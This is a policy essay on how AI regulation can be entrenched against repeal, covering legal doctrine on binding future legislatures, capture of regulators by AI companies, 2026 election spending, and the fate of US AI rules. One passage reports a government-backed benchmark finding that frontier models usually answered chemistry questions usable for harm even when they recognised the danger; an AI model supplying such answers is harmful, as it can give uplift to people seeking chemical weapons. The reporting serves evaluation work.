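Philosophers are still working on the puzzle. Manish Oza argued in 2025 that people reasoning under a legal system's highest rule can conclude that the rule is invalid, and that this conclusion is a legal reason to replace the rule. Alma Diamond, who reviewed the argument for Jotwell in June 2026, doubts that it explains why the final step counts as legal reasoning.

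If Hart and Suber are right, a clause against repeal lasts only as long as judges and officials treat it as binding. The people who apply an AI statute would therefore matter at least as much as its wording, since even a well-drafted clause would protect little if courts let a simple majority ignore it.

### Why one legislature cannot usually bind the next

British and American courts normally let a simple majority override a clause in an ordinary statute that restricts its own repeal. When two statutes conflict, they apply the later one. The usual justification is that each legislature has the same authority as the one before it, and that today's majority is entitled to govern itself. Ohio's legislature, for example, once "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. In 1879 the US Supreme Court held that this did not bind later legislatures.

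Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power a parliament could have. A parliament with "continuing" power can make any law at any time, so no earlier parliament can limit it. If its power is "self-embracing", it can also limit itself permanently. Hart thought that only the practice of a country's courts and officials could show which kind its parliament has. British courts and officials treat Parliament's power as continuing.

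Hart argued that even a parliament with continuing power may be able to make repeal harder, as long as repeal remains possible. The best-known case comes from Australia. In 1929 a conservative government in New South Wales feared that a future Labor government would abolish the upper house of the state parliament. It had parliament add section 7A to the state constitution, which required a referendum to abolish the upper house. Subsection 6 also required a referendum to repeal section 7A itself.

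Labor won the next election. In late 1930 both houses passed a bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the upper house, and the government put neither to a referendum. Members of the upper house sued. The government argued that a legislature cannot bind its successors. The High Court of Australia (1931) ruled against the government by three to two, and the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, agreed.

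The Privy Council's decision in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) rests on a British statute of 1865, which gave colonial legislatures full power over their own constitutions, provided they passed such laws in whatever "manner and form" the law in force required. A referendum counted as a manner and form, so the bill to repeal section 7A needed one too, which ruled out the two-step route.

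George Rich, one of the Australian judges, also reasoned that the voters had become part of the legislature for the purpose of abolishing the upper house. On this view, section 7A changed who belonged to the legislature rather than binding it. That makes the result easier to reconcile with continuing power, because the legislature as now composed can still do anything.

The case supports procedural protection but not much more. The restriction held because the 1865 statute ranked above the New South Wales parliament, and a fully sovereign parliament has no such law above it. The judges also upheld a procedure that the government could have followed, whereas a requirement that 99% of voters approve would in practice prohibit repeal, even though it is formally a procedure. Still, the protection lasted. When New South Wales finally held a referendum on abolishing its upper house in 1961, voters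 rejected abolition, and the house still sits.

### Should legislatures have the power?

Posner and Vermeule think legislatures should be free to bind their successors, within whatever limits the constitution sets. They point out that legislatures already shape the choices of later ones when they create agencies, sign contracts or write sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a set date. They also think entrenchment would often be useful. Lenders might charge a government less if it could not repudiate its debts without a supermajority. Members of Congress who expect to give in to pressure from their districts could commit in advance to letting an independent commission decide which military bases to close.

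Similarly, an AI developer deciding whether to build an expensive testing programme would like to know that the duty to test will still bind its competitors in five years. Legislators who support that duty now may expect heavy lobbying later and want to prevent themselves from giving in to it.

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that this proposal would in effect let a bare majority of Congress pass constitutional amendments. They argue that the original meaning of the US Constitution forbids it. As a matter of policy, they would generally accept only "symmetric" entrenchment, in which a law passes by the same supermajority that its repeal would require. The parliament that created the invented AI Licensing Authority could then require a two-thirds vote for repeal only if two-thirds had voted for the statute. This would stop a government with a narrow majority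 from locking in its programme shortly before an election. They also expect the higher threshold to improve the laws that pass, which would compensate for the added danger of making those laws hard to remove.

In *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, Sterk (2003) criticises Posner and Vermeule for not settling whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes. They maintain that such statutes bind later legislatures whether or not courts enforce them, which Sterk finds incoherent. Sterk also warns that special interests would use entrenchment to protect their gains from repeal. If law depends on acceptance, as Hart thought, the criticism about enforcement is serious, because a majority that wants to repeal a law has little reason to hold back when nobody will enforce the entrenchment against it.

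A parliament can also get round an entrenched rule without changing its text. Posner and Vermeule imagine one evading a rule about bicycles in a park by reclassifying newer bicycles as "shmicycles", ordering the park police to concentrate on litter, or closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area". A parliament could evade an AI statute in the same way, by narrowing the definition of a training run or telling the Authority's staff to work on something else. Posner and Vermeule answer that judges already have to spot disguised evasion in tax and constitutional cases. That is a fair reply about definitions, but it works less well for budgets and staffing, which courts rarely police. Entrenchment therefore protects a regime much better against amendment than against disabling.

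Politicians can also make a policy last without any special clause, which Levinson and Sachs (2015) call functional entrenchment. A party can redraw electoral districts, restrict who may vote, or move decisions to courts, agencies and international bodies that its successors do not control. Levinson and Sachs find only an "uneasy" case for policing formal clauses while leaving these methods alone.

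### Principles beyond amendment

A constitution ranks above ordinary statutes, so a clause in it can bind the legislature. Schmitt argued in *Constitutional Theory* (1928) that the power to amend a constitution is also limited. He distinguished this amending power, which the constitution grants, from constituent power, which a people uses to make fundamental decisions such as to be a democracy or a republic. In his view, those who hold the amending power may revise particular provisions but may not abolish those decisions.

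West Germany's Basic Law contains an eternity clause, Article 79(3), which forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the principles of democracy and the rule of law, the division of the country into states, or the states' role in making federal law. The clause does not list itself among the things it protects, so on a literal reading legislators could still take the two-step route of repealing it first and then amending the principles it covers. Most German constitutional lawyers hold that the clause protects itself by implication.

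The Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). In 1970, with three judges dissenting, it upheld an amendment that let the state tap some telephones without court review. So the clause has either deterred amendments or proved unnecessary, and we cannot tell which from its record. The clause also restrains only parliament, since under Article 146 the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

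India's constitution of 1950 has no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court developed an unwritten one. In a 1965 lecture in India, the German scholar Dieter Conrad had suggested that the power to amend has implied limits, and Indian lawyers took the argument to court. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the judges held by seven to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". Judges have since ruled, case by case, that this structure includes democracy, secularism, federalism and judicial review.

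Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government tried to overturn this doctrine by amendment. In 1976, during a state of emergency, parliament inserted a clause declaring its power to amend the constitution unlimited. The court struck that clause down in *Minerva Mills* (1980). It reasoned that parliament's power to amend was limited and that parliament could not use it to remove those limits. The ruling made the basic structure self-entrenching, because the limit on amendment became part of what parliament could not amend.

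The doctrine gives judges great power, including over matters that concern them directly. In 2014 the Indian parliament, with almost no opposition, passed an amendment that would have given the law minister and two outside members a part in choosing senior judges. The court struck it down in 2015, holding that judicial independence is part of the basic structure. The ruling protected the court from the government, as supporters said, but it also kept judges in control of choosing their own colleagues, as critics said.

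Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) gives the idea its fullest modern defence, without Schmitt's belief in a homogeneous people. Roznai treats the amending power as delegated by the people. Whoever holds it is a trustee and may not destroy what is held in trust, even if the constitution has no eternity clause. The people keep their constituent power and may replace the whole constitution. Roznai also thinks courts should intervene less when an amendment process involves the public widely, because such a process is closer to constituent power.

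The appeal to the people is the weak point, because a people can act only through some procedure, such as a vote or a convention, and someone has to decide which procedures count. In practice judges decide that, as well as what the people originally placed beyond amendment. Roznai's scale of public involvement narrows the judges' discretion but does not remove it. A different objection, that the people of one generation have no right to bind those of the next, applies to all entrenchment.

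### How long protected rules last

Eternity clauses have become common. By Roznai's count, 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 contained an unamendable provision. The share rose to 27% for 1945 to 1988 and to more than half for 1989 to 2013.

Most constitutions do not last long enough to test such provisions. When a country replaces its constitution, any eternity clause in the old one normally lapses. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates the life expectancy of national constitutions since 1789 at 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer if they were detailed, if a wide range of groups had helped make them, and if they were reasonably easy to amend.

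The finding about amendment suggests that too much protection can shorten a constitution's life, because people who cannot amend it may eventually replace it. But the evidence is only a correlation, and political stability may make it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep a constitution. The pattern also might not hold for regulators, since replacing a regulator is much less drastic than replacing a constitution.

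*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) argues that entrenchment favours small changes to the law, because these are easier to get past many opponents, even though it makes more sense to wait and then make a large change, since any change has fixed costs whatever its size. An AI rule that defines dangerous systems by the amount of computation used to train them might need a complete rewrite after a few years, but an entrenched version would more likely just get a new threshold.

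An eternity clause can also fail without being amended, if politicians can replace the judges who interpret it. The Honduran constitution of 1982 barred presidents from serving again and put this ban beyond amendment. In December 2012 the country's congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed and replaced four of the five judges on the constitutional chamber of the supreme court. Hernández became president in 2014. In 2015 the new judges ruled the ban inapplicable, and in 2017 he ran again and was declared the winner.

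### How much three vetoes are worth

Entrenchment usually works by requiring more people or more bodies to agree to a change. Suppose the parliament that created the AI Licensing Authority requires the lower house, the upper house and a council of regional governments all to consent before anyone can repeal the licensing duty. Repealing this requirement also takes all three consents, so the lower house cannot remove the other two vetoes on its own.

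If each body would agree to repeal in 30% of years, independently of the others, the chance that all three agree in a given year is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The duty then has a 97.3% chance of surviving any one year and a 0.973¹⁰, or about 76%, chance of surviving ten. If the lower house could repeal the duty alone, the duty's ten-year chance of survival would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Now suppose the three bodies always make the same decision, perhaps because one party controls them all. Each would still agree to repeal in 30% of years, but in the same years. The second and third vetoes would then add no protection, and the law's chance of lasting ten years would fall back to 3%.

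Real bodies fall between these extremes. The table includes cases where the bodies all make the same decision in one year out of ten and decide independently in the other nine.

| Who must agree to repeal | Chance of repeal in a year | Chance the duty lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 30% | 3% |
| Three bodies that always move together | 30% | 3% |
| Three independent bodies | 2.7% | 76% |
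| Three bodies that move together one year in ten | 5.4% | 57% |
| Four independent bodies | 0.8% | 92% |
| Four bodies that move together one year in ten | 3.7% | 68% |

Three bodies that never act together protect the duty better than four that occasionally do. A drafter worried about repeal might therefore do better to keep the existing bodies independent than to add another.

Capture matters here because it makes the bodies more likely to support repeal at the same time. A large AI company might fund campaigns for both houses, promise data centres to the regional governments and give all three the same expert briefings. Repeal would still formally require all three to agree, but their decisions would no longer be independent. Capture can also make each body more willing to repeal. If each body's chance of agreeing to repeal rose from 30% to 50% while the three stayed independent, the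 duty's chance of lasting ten years would fall from 76% to 26%.

Bodies can also change their views together for honest reasons. All three might decide during a recession that the licensing duty costs too much, or conclude from new research that it does no good. The calculation also assumes that a body's view in one year is independent of its view the year before, although legislators tend to hold the same views from one year to the next. If each body's view stayed fixed for the whole decade, the duty would have a 97% chance of lasting ten years with three independent bodies and a 70% chance with one.

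## How do AI companies gain influence over their regulators?

Three vetoes protect a rule only while nobody can sway all three of the bodies that hold them at once, and a large AI company can try to do so in several ways. Stigler's theory of capture explains why companies often succeed. Suppose a rule moves $300 million from 100 million consumers to three firms. Each consumer loses $3, too little to be worth writing to a legislator about, while each firm gains $100 million and can spend a fraction of it on lobbyists. Stigler thought industries in effect give politicians votes and money in exchange for regulation. He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found that limits were stricter where trucks threatened the railways more.

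The same logic can produce weak rules. A developer that avoids a year of safety testing saves a great deal, while millions of people each bear a little of the added risk.

### What counts as proof

Stigler's evidence mostly concerned who gained from a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Harvard scholars, thought researchers diagnosed capture too readily from such evidence. The book they edited, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), sets a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

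To look like capture, a company's influence must change a regulator's decision in a way that harms the public. Suppose a company asks a hypothetical AI Licensing Authority to drop a safety test, and the Authority does so. The case looks like capture only if the test worked and the Authority would otherwise have kept it. If the test never caught a dangerous model, dropping it did not harm the public. If the Authority's engineers had already decided to scrap it, the company's request made no difference.

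Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. Weak capture is a reason to repair an agency, though people often cite capture as a reason to abolish one.

### What experts and newspapers report

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to find out which methods AI companies use. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts called each method important.

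| Method | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, and meet officials in private or at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers and supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold or select facts about their systems |
| Status | 7 | Rely on the prestige of executives and engineers |
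| Media capture | 7 | Pay for content, co-host events, cultivate journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Fund campaigns, offer speaking engagements |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slow down the bodies that write standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Submit more than officials can assess |

These counts reflect what informed people had noticed, not how well each method works. The sample was small and not random, and no government in the US, UK or EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence.

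Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two readers labelled each article, and the team recorded 249 instances. They state that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

That caution is warranted. The count depends heavily on who chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection of articles on AI regulation that experts had put together, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The two readers at first agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100 articles and settled the rest by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as ignoring copyright law or hyping a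 product, need not involve influence over a regulator. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth" of capture and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency, which is more than a count of reported tactics can support.

### Agenda-setting and lobbying

Companies often start setting the agenda before anyone has drafted a law. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly tell officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or that they must choose between safety and innovation. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which legislators may then treat as the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies also move the argument into technical detail, and compared this to debating the military using statistics that only the military can produce.

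Officials repeat the industry's arguments, but this is weak evidence of capture. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 federal actions, and the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, wrote that much of it echoed lobbyists' talking points. The administration favoured deregulation in many industries, so it could have reached the same position on AI without being lobbied.

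AI companies gain influence partly through lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. Trade associations also present their position as the consensus of a whole industry. One interviewee thought this was the biggest channel of influence, because governments so often defer to industry. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The meeting figures don't show this, because they cover who met whom but not what anyone asked for or conceded.

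### Information that only companies have

A company can exploit regulators' dependence on it for information by disclosing too little or too much. Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that OpenAI had released less information about GPT-4 than about earlier models. They also described companies that answer official questions slowly or publicise only flattering uses of their products. Companies can also submit so much technical material that officials and other groups cannot keep up, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". AI systems can now write such material cheaply.

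American agencies must usually invite public comment before they make a rule, so these comments are a good place to look for information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

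Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies flood agencies with evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and were not reliably more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

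However, counting citations misses the industry's main advantage, which is companies' unpublished knowledge of their own models. Companies can use that knowledge in a comment, or withhold it, without citing a source. Trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, may also be making formal arguments for their members. Many of the 40 consultations have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything.

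Studies of other fields reach different conclusions. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Jobs, research money and a shared outlook

People who move between government and industry bring contacts and knowledge, and officials who hope to work for a company may be reluctant to offend it. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it, then lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This is good evidence of a deliberate effort to shape the law in the company's favor. The final Act does exempt many open-source models from some duties,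 but it is hard to show that this went against the public interest, because open models also help researchers and small firms.

The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Companies have also helped pay for technical advisers in government. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to attempt the most extreme forms of regulation. This effect could be a sign of either capture or competence.

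Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile moves between government and industry in their 100 articles, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in office. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter, though one expected them to approach the scale seen in the defence sector once a line of AI law can determine whether a company succeeds. The prospect of an industry job may also lead an official to write demanding rules, because companies will pay well for someone who understands them.

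Companies also influence the experts whom regulators consult. They fund university laboratories, employ professors part-time and control the computing power needed for research on large models. They can do this without changing anyone's mind, by supporting academics who already agree with them. Technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of AI, including those where Wei and colleagues and Birhane and colleagues presented their papers on capture. Sponsorship therefore does not prevent criticism, although it may affect which research gets done. The press also favours company sources. In an analysis cited by Birhane and colleagues, 67% of the quotations in the *New York Times*'s AI coverage came from technology companies and 6% from civil society.

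Officials can also adopt the industry's outlook without anyone offering them anything. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date. Some scholars argue that bank regulators had come to identify with bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, but none of the interviewees suggested that regulators identify with AI companies in this way. Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply to a shared outlook, because such an outlook can influence policy without anyone in the industry intending it. A shared outlook is also hard to remedy, and many of the interviewees thought targeted measures would fail.

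### Election spending in 2026

Donations and gifts came up as important in only four interviews in early 2024. By the US midterm elections of November 2026, money from the AI industry was paying for campaigns across the country, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, got most of its money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants a "national regulatory framework for AI", which the news outlet NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Its main rival, Public First, whose chief backer is Anthropic, wants stricter safeguards. A third camp, made up of populist groups, attacks the AI industry's political power and gets money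 from teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors.

Two counts of the spending seem to differ on which side spent more. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the groups that favour regulation well ahead. The tracker behind Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* puts the industry-backed network ahead of its main rival.

| | Gage, as of 6 November | Citation Needed |
|---|---|---|
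| Against strict regulation | $27.9 million (all groups) | $37.3 million (Leading the Future network only) |
| For stricter regulation | $44.4 million (all groups) | $23.3 million (Public First network only) |

Part of the explanation is that Gage's higher figure includes the populists and other allies of Public First. But Gage's figure for the industry side also looks too low. It comes from the publication Transformer's tracker, which automatically collects federal filings for a selected list of committees, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Transformer's *Think Big* gives $18.8 million for Leading the Future's Democratic arm, close to Citation Needed's figure. Subtracting that from Gage's industry figure would leave only about $9 million for the rest of the industry side, compared with nearly $19 million in Citation Needed's count.

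Other evidence supports the higher total. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, according to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's official website. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports roughly $10 million more for the general election, which brings the total to at least $34 million.

If Citation Needed's figure of $37.3 million is right, the groups favouring regulation still spent more, but their lead falls from $16.5 million to about $7 million. That lead depends on spending by the populists and smaller allies. Public First alone spent less than Leading the Future, even using the higher figure of $18.5 million for Public First's Democratic arm from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*.

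Totals for money raised are less reliable, because committees pass money to each other. Think Big reported raising $25 million, of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future, so adding the two committees' receipts counts the $24.5 million twice. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes $20 million of such transfers in one quarter. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups on both sides, but that total includes gifts to nonprofits and money that super PACs had not spent.

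The filings also leave gaps. Public First (2026) reported only $3.9 million in contributions to its lead committee for the first half of the year. Much more money reached its network through an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors and gave about $15 million to the network's Democratic arm. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, according to Gage, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the use of its money for elections. Even with that condition, the donation can free other donors' money for campaigns. On the other side, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two Leading the Future committees used shell companies to hide whom they paid.

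The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the claim in an early ad against Bores that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The ad is unusually direct evidence that its backers intended to oppose state AI laws. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped defeat an opponent without gaining a friendlier vote.

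In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it chose, including a Senate race in South Carolina, and won mainly in safe seats. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. All ten candidates the two main populist groups opposed in the general election lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. As Gage warns, this makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing.

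Campaign ads funded by AI super PACs often avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that one network praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and a Texas Republican for being a "MAGA warrior". Voters who respond to such ads aren't telling the winner what to do about AI, but the winner knows who paid for the ads.

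Election results cannot show whether the spending frightened politicians it did not target. The cryptocurrency industry used this model in 2024 and later got a major law it wanted. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028, but its threat is less convincing after these losses.

### Do strict rules serve the companies that ask for them?

Opponents of AI regulation make the reverse accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. On this view, established developers already do most of what safety rules require, so the rules cost them little but keep out start-ups that cannot afford to comply. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' interviews thought some large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law and force competitors to match them.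 Wei and colleagues also question whether some of the accusers are sincere, citing the firm of Andreessen and Horowitz, who later funded Leading the Future.

A company can sincerely believe in a policy and still be guilty of capture. Carpenter and Moss ask whether an industry intended to shift policy, and a company can intend this while believing that the public will benefit. Anthropic may believe that strict rules would prevent a catastrophe, and Andreessen and Horowitz may believe that such rules would slow progress and help China. Both sides have spent heavily to influence the law. Proving capture by either side would also require evidence that policy shifted in its favor and that the public was harmed as a result.

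The case against Anthropic is weak on both points. Federal policy has mostly moved towards lighter regulation. New York and California have passed safety laws, but their main duties fall on the largest developers, so they do little to keep start-ups out. A costly licence for every developer would fit Stigler's theory better. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed using AI rules to limit competition. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said AI companies had yet to build businesses worth protecting, which was more plausible in 2024 than it is now.

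Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue instead that companies use technical claims about AI safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. If so, talk of safety could lead to capture through weak rules rather than strict ones.

Safety researchers and charities are not a regulated industry, so they cannot capture a regulator in Stigler's sense, though they can still persuade it to adopt bad rules. Public First is a closer case because Anthropic, a regulated company, pays for much of its work. To prove capture there, a critic would need something like a company memo proposing a licensing requirement because rivals could not meet it, followed by a law that imposed the requirement and did more to exclude competitors than to make AI safer. The public evidence against Anthropic is much weaker than that.

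## Which AI rules have been repealed, delayed or overridden, and which have survived?

Since January 2025, many AI rules have come under attack in the United States and Europe, and some are much harder to undo than others. A president can revoke an executive order alone and quickly. Undoing a state law takes an act of the state legislature or Congress, or a court ruling. Amending an EU regulation takes a proposal from the European Commission and the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council. The rules have fallen only partly in order of how easy they are to undo.

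### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but one part required companies that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model to report the training run and the results of safety tests to the government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for the national defence.

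President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. He did not need Congress's approval because the order was not a statute. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform the year before, arguing that the order hindered innovation and pushed left-wing ideas into the technology. Critics also had a reasonable legal complaint that Biden had stretched a defence production law to regulate software without asking Congress.

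Parts of Biden's AI order survived its repeal. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on how agencies use AI, but the new instructions still required agencies to have chief AI officers and to take minimum precautions with high-impact systems. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations reappeared in California's 2025 safety law and in a House bill of July 2026.

The administration later grew more worried about powerful models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. At the start of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable of their time). The next president can revoke that order just as quickly.

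### The AI Safety Institute

The Department of Commerce created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) soon after Biden's order. The small testing centre had lost two directors by the summer of 2026. No statute required it to exist, so Trump could have closed it. Instead, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

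Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators should no longer have to put up with it. Under its new mandate the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign systems. Its mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task less obviously suited to a testing body.

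Observers disagreed about how much the centre had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought its core mission was the same despite the new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

The testing work continued. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a February 2025 research agreement with Scale AI. In October 2026 the agreement produced a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, a subject the government chose. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

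By then the centre had a third name, which used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Its current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The name changes seem to have done less harm than the turnover in leadership and the silence about results. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported the latest departure in July, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to ABC News. The centre still issues guidance on how to test models but says much less about what its own tests find. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system adds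 to what a person could do without it.

### Washington against the states

US federal law can override state law, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters feared that subjecting developers to fifty different sets of rules would slow the United States in its competition with China.

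The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes its defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin overstates senators' opposition to the idea, because some who wanted a moratorium, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

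That helps explain why the idea came back so soon. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that in November Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block state enforcement. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot displace state law. Only the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and regulations that agencies make under statutes can do that, so the order worked indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the federal money for broadband.

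Part of the plan relied on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The administration argues that if a state law pushes a developer to alter accurate outputs so that different groups fare equally, the altered outputs would mislead users, and the state law would therefore conflict with the federal ban on deception. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement taking this position. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

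No court had settled the question by the end of November. The Justice Department has also supported a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to overturn Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. In August the department filed a statement of interest, a document that gives a court the federal government's view of someone else's case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported the filing a few weeks after the EU banned much the same kind of system.

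### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado is the only state whose main AI law did not survive, and it was the state's own legislature that replaced it. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the risks. In August 2025 legislators postponed the Act's start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC objected that the new law drops many of the safety and testing requirements.

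xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old Act, and Colorado gave way before any court ruled. It would be easy to credit the lawsuits, but the state's doubts were older than they were. Polis had signed the Act in 2024 with stated reservations about its effect on innovation and had asked legislators to improve it before it applied. They had already postponed it once when Trump's order named the Act as an example of what was wrong with state regulation. The suits may have hurried the rewrite or made it weaker, but nobody can say by how much.

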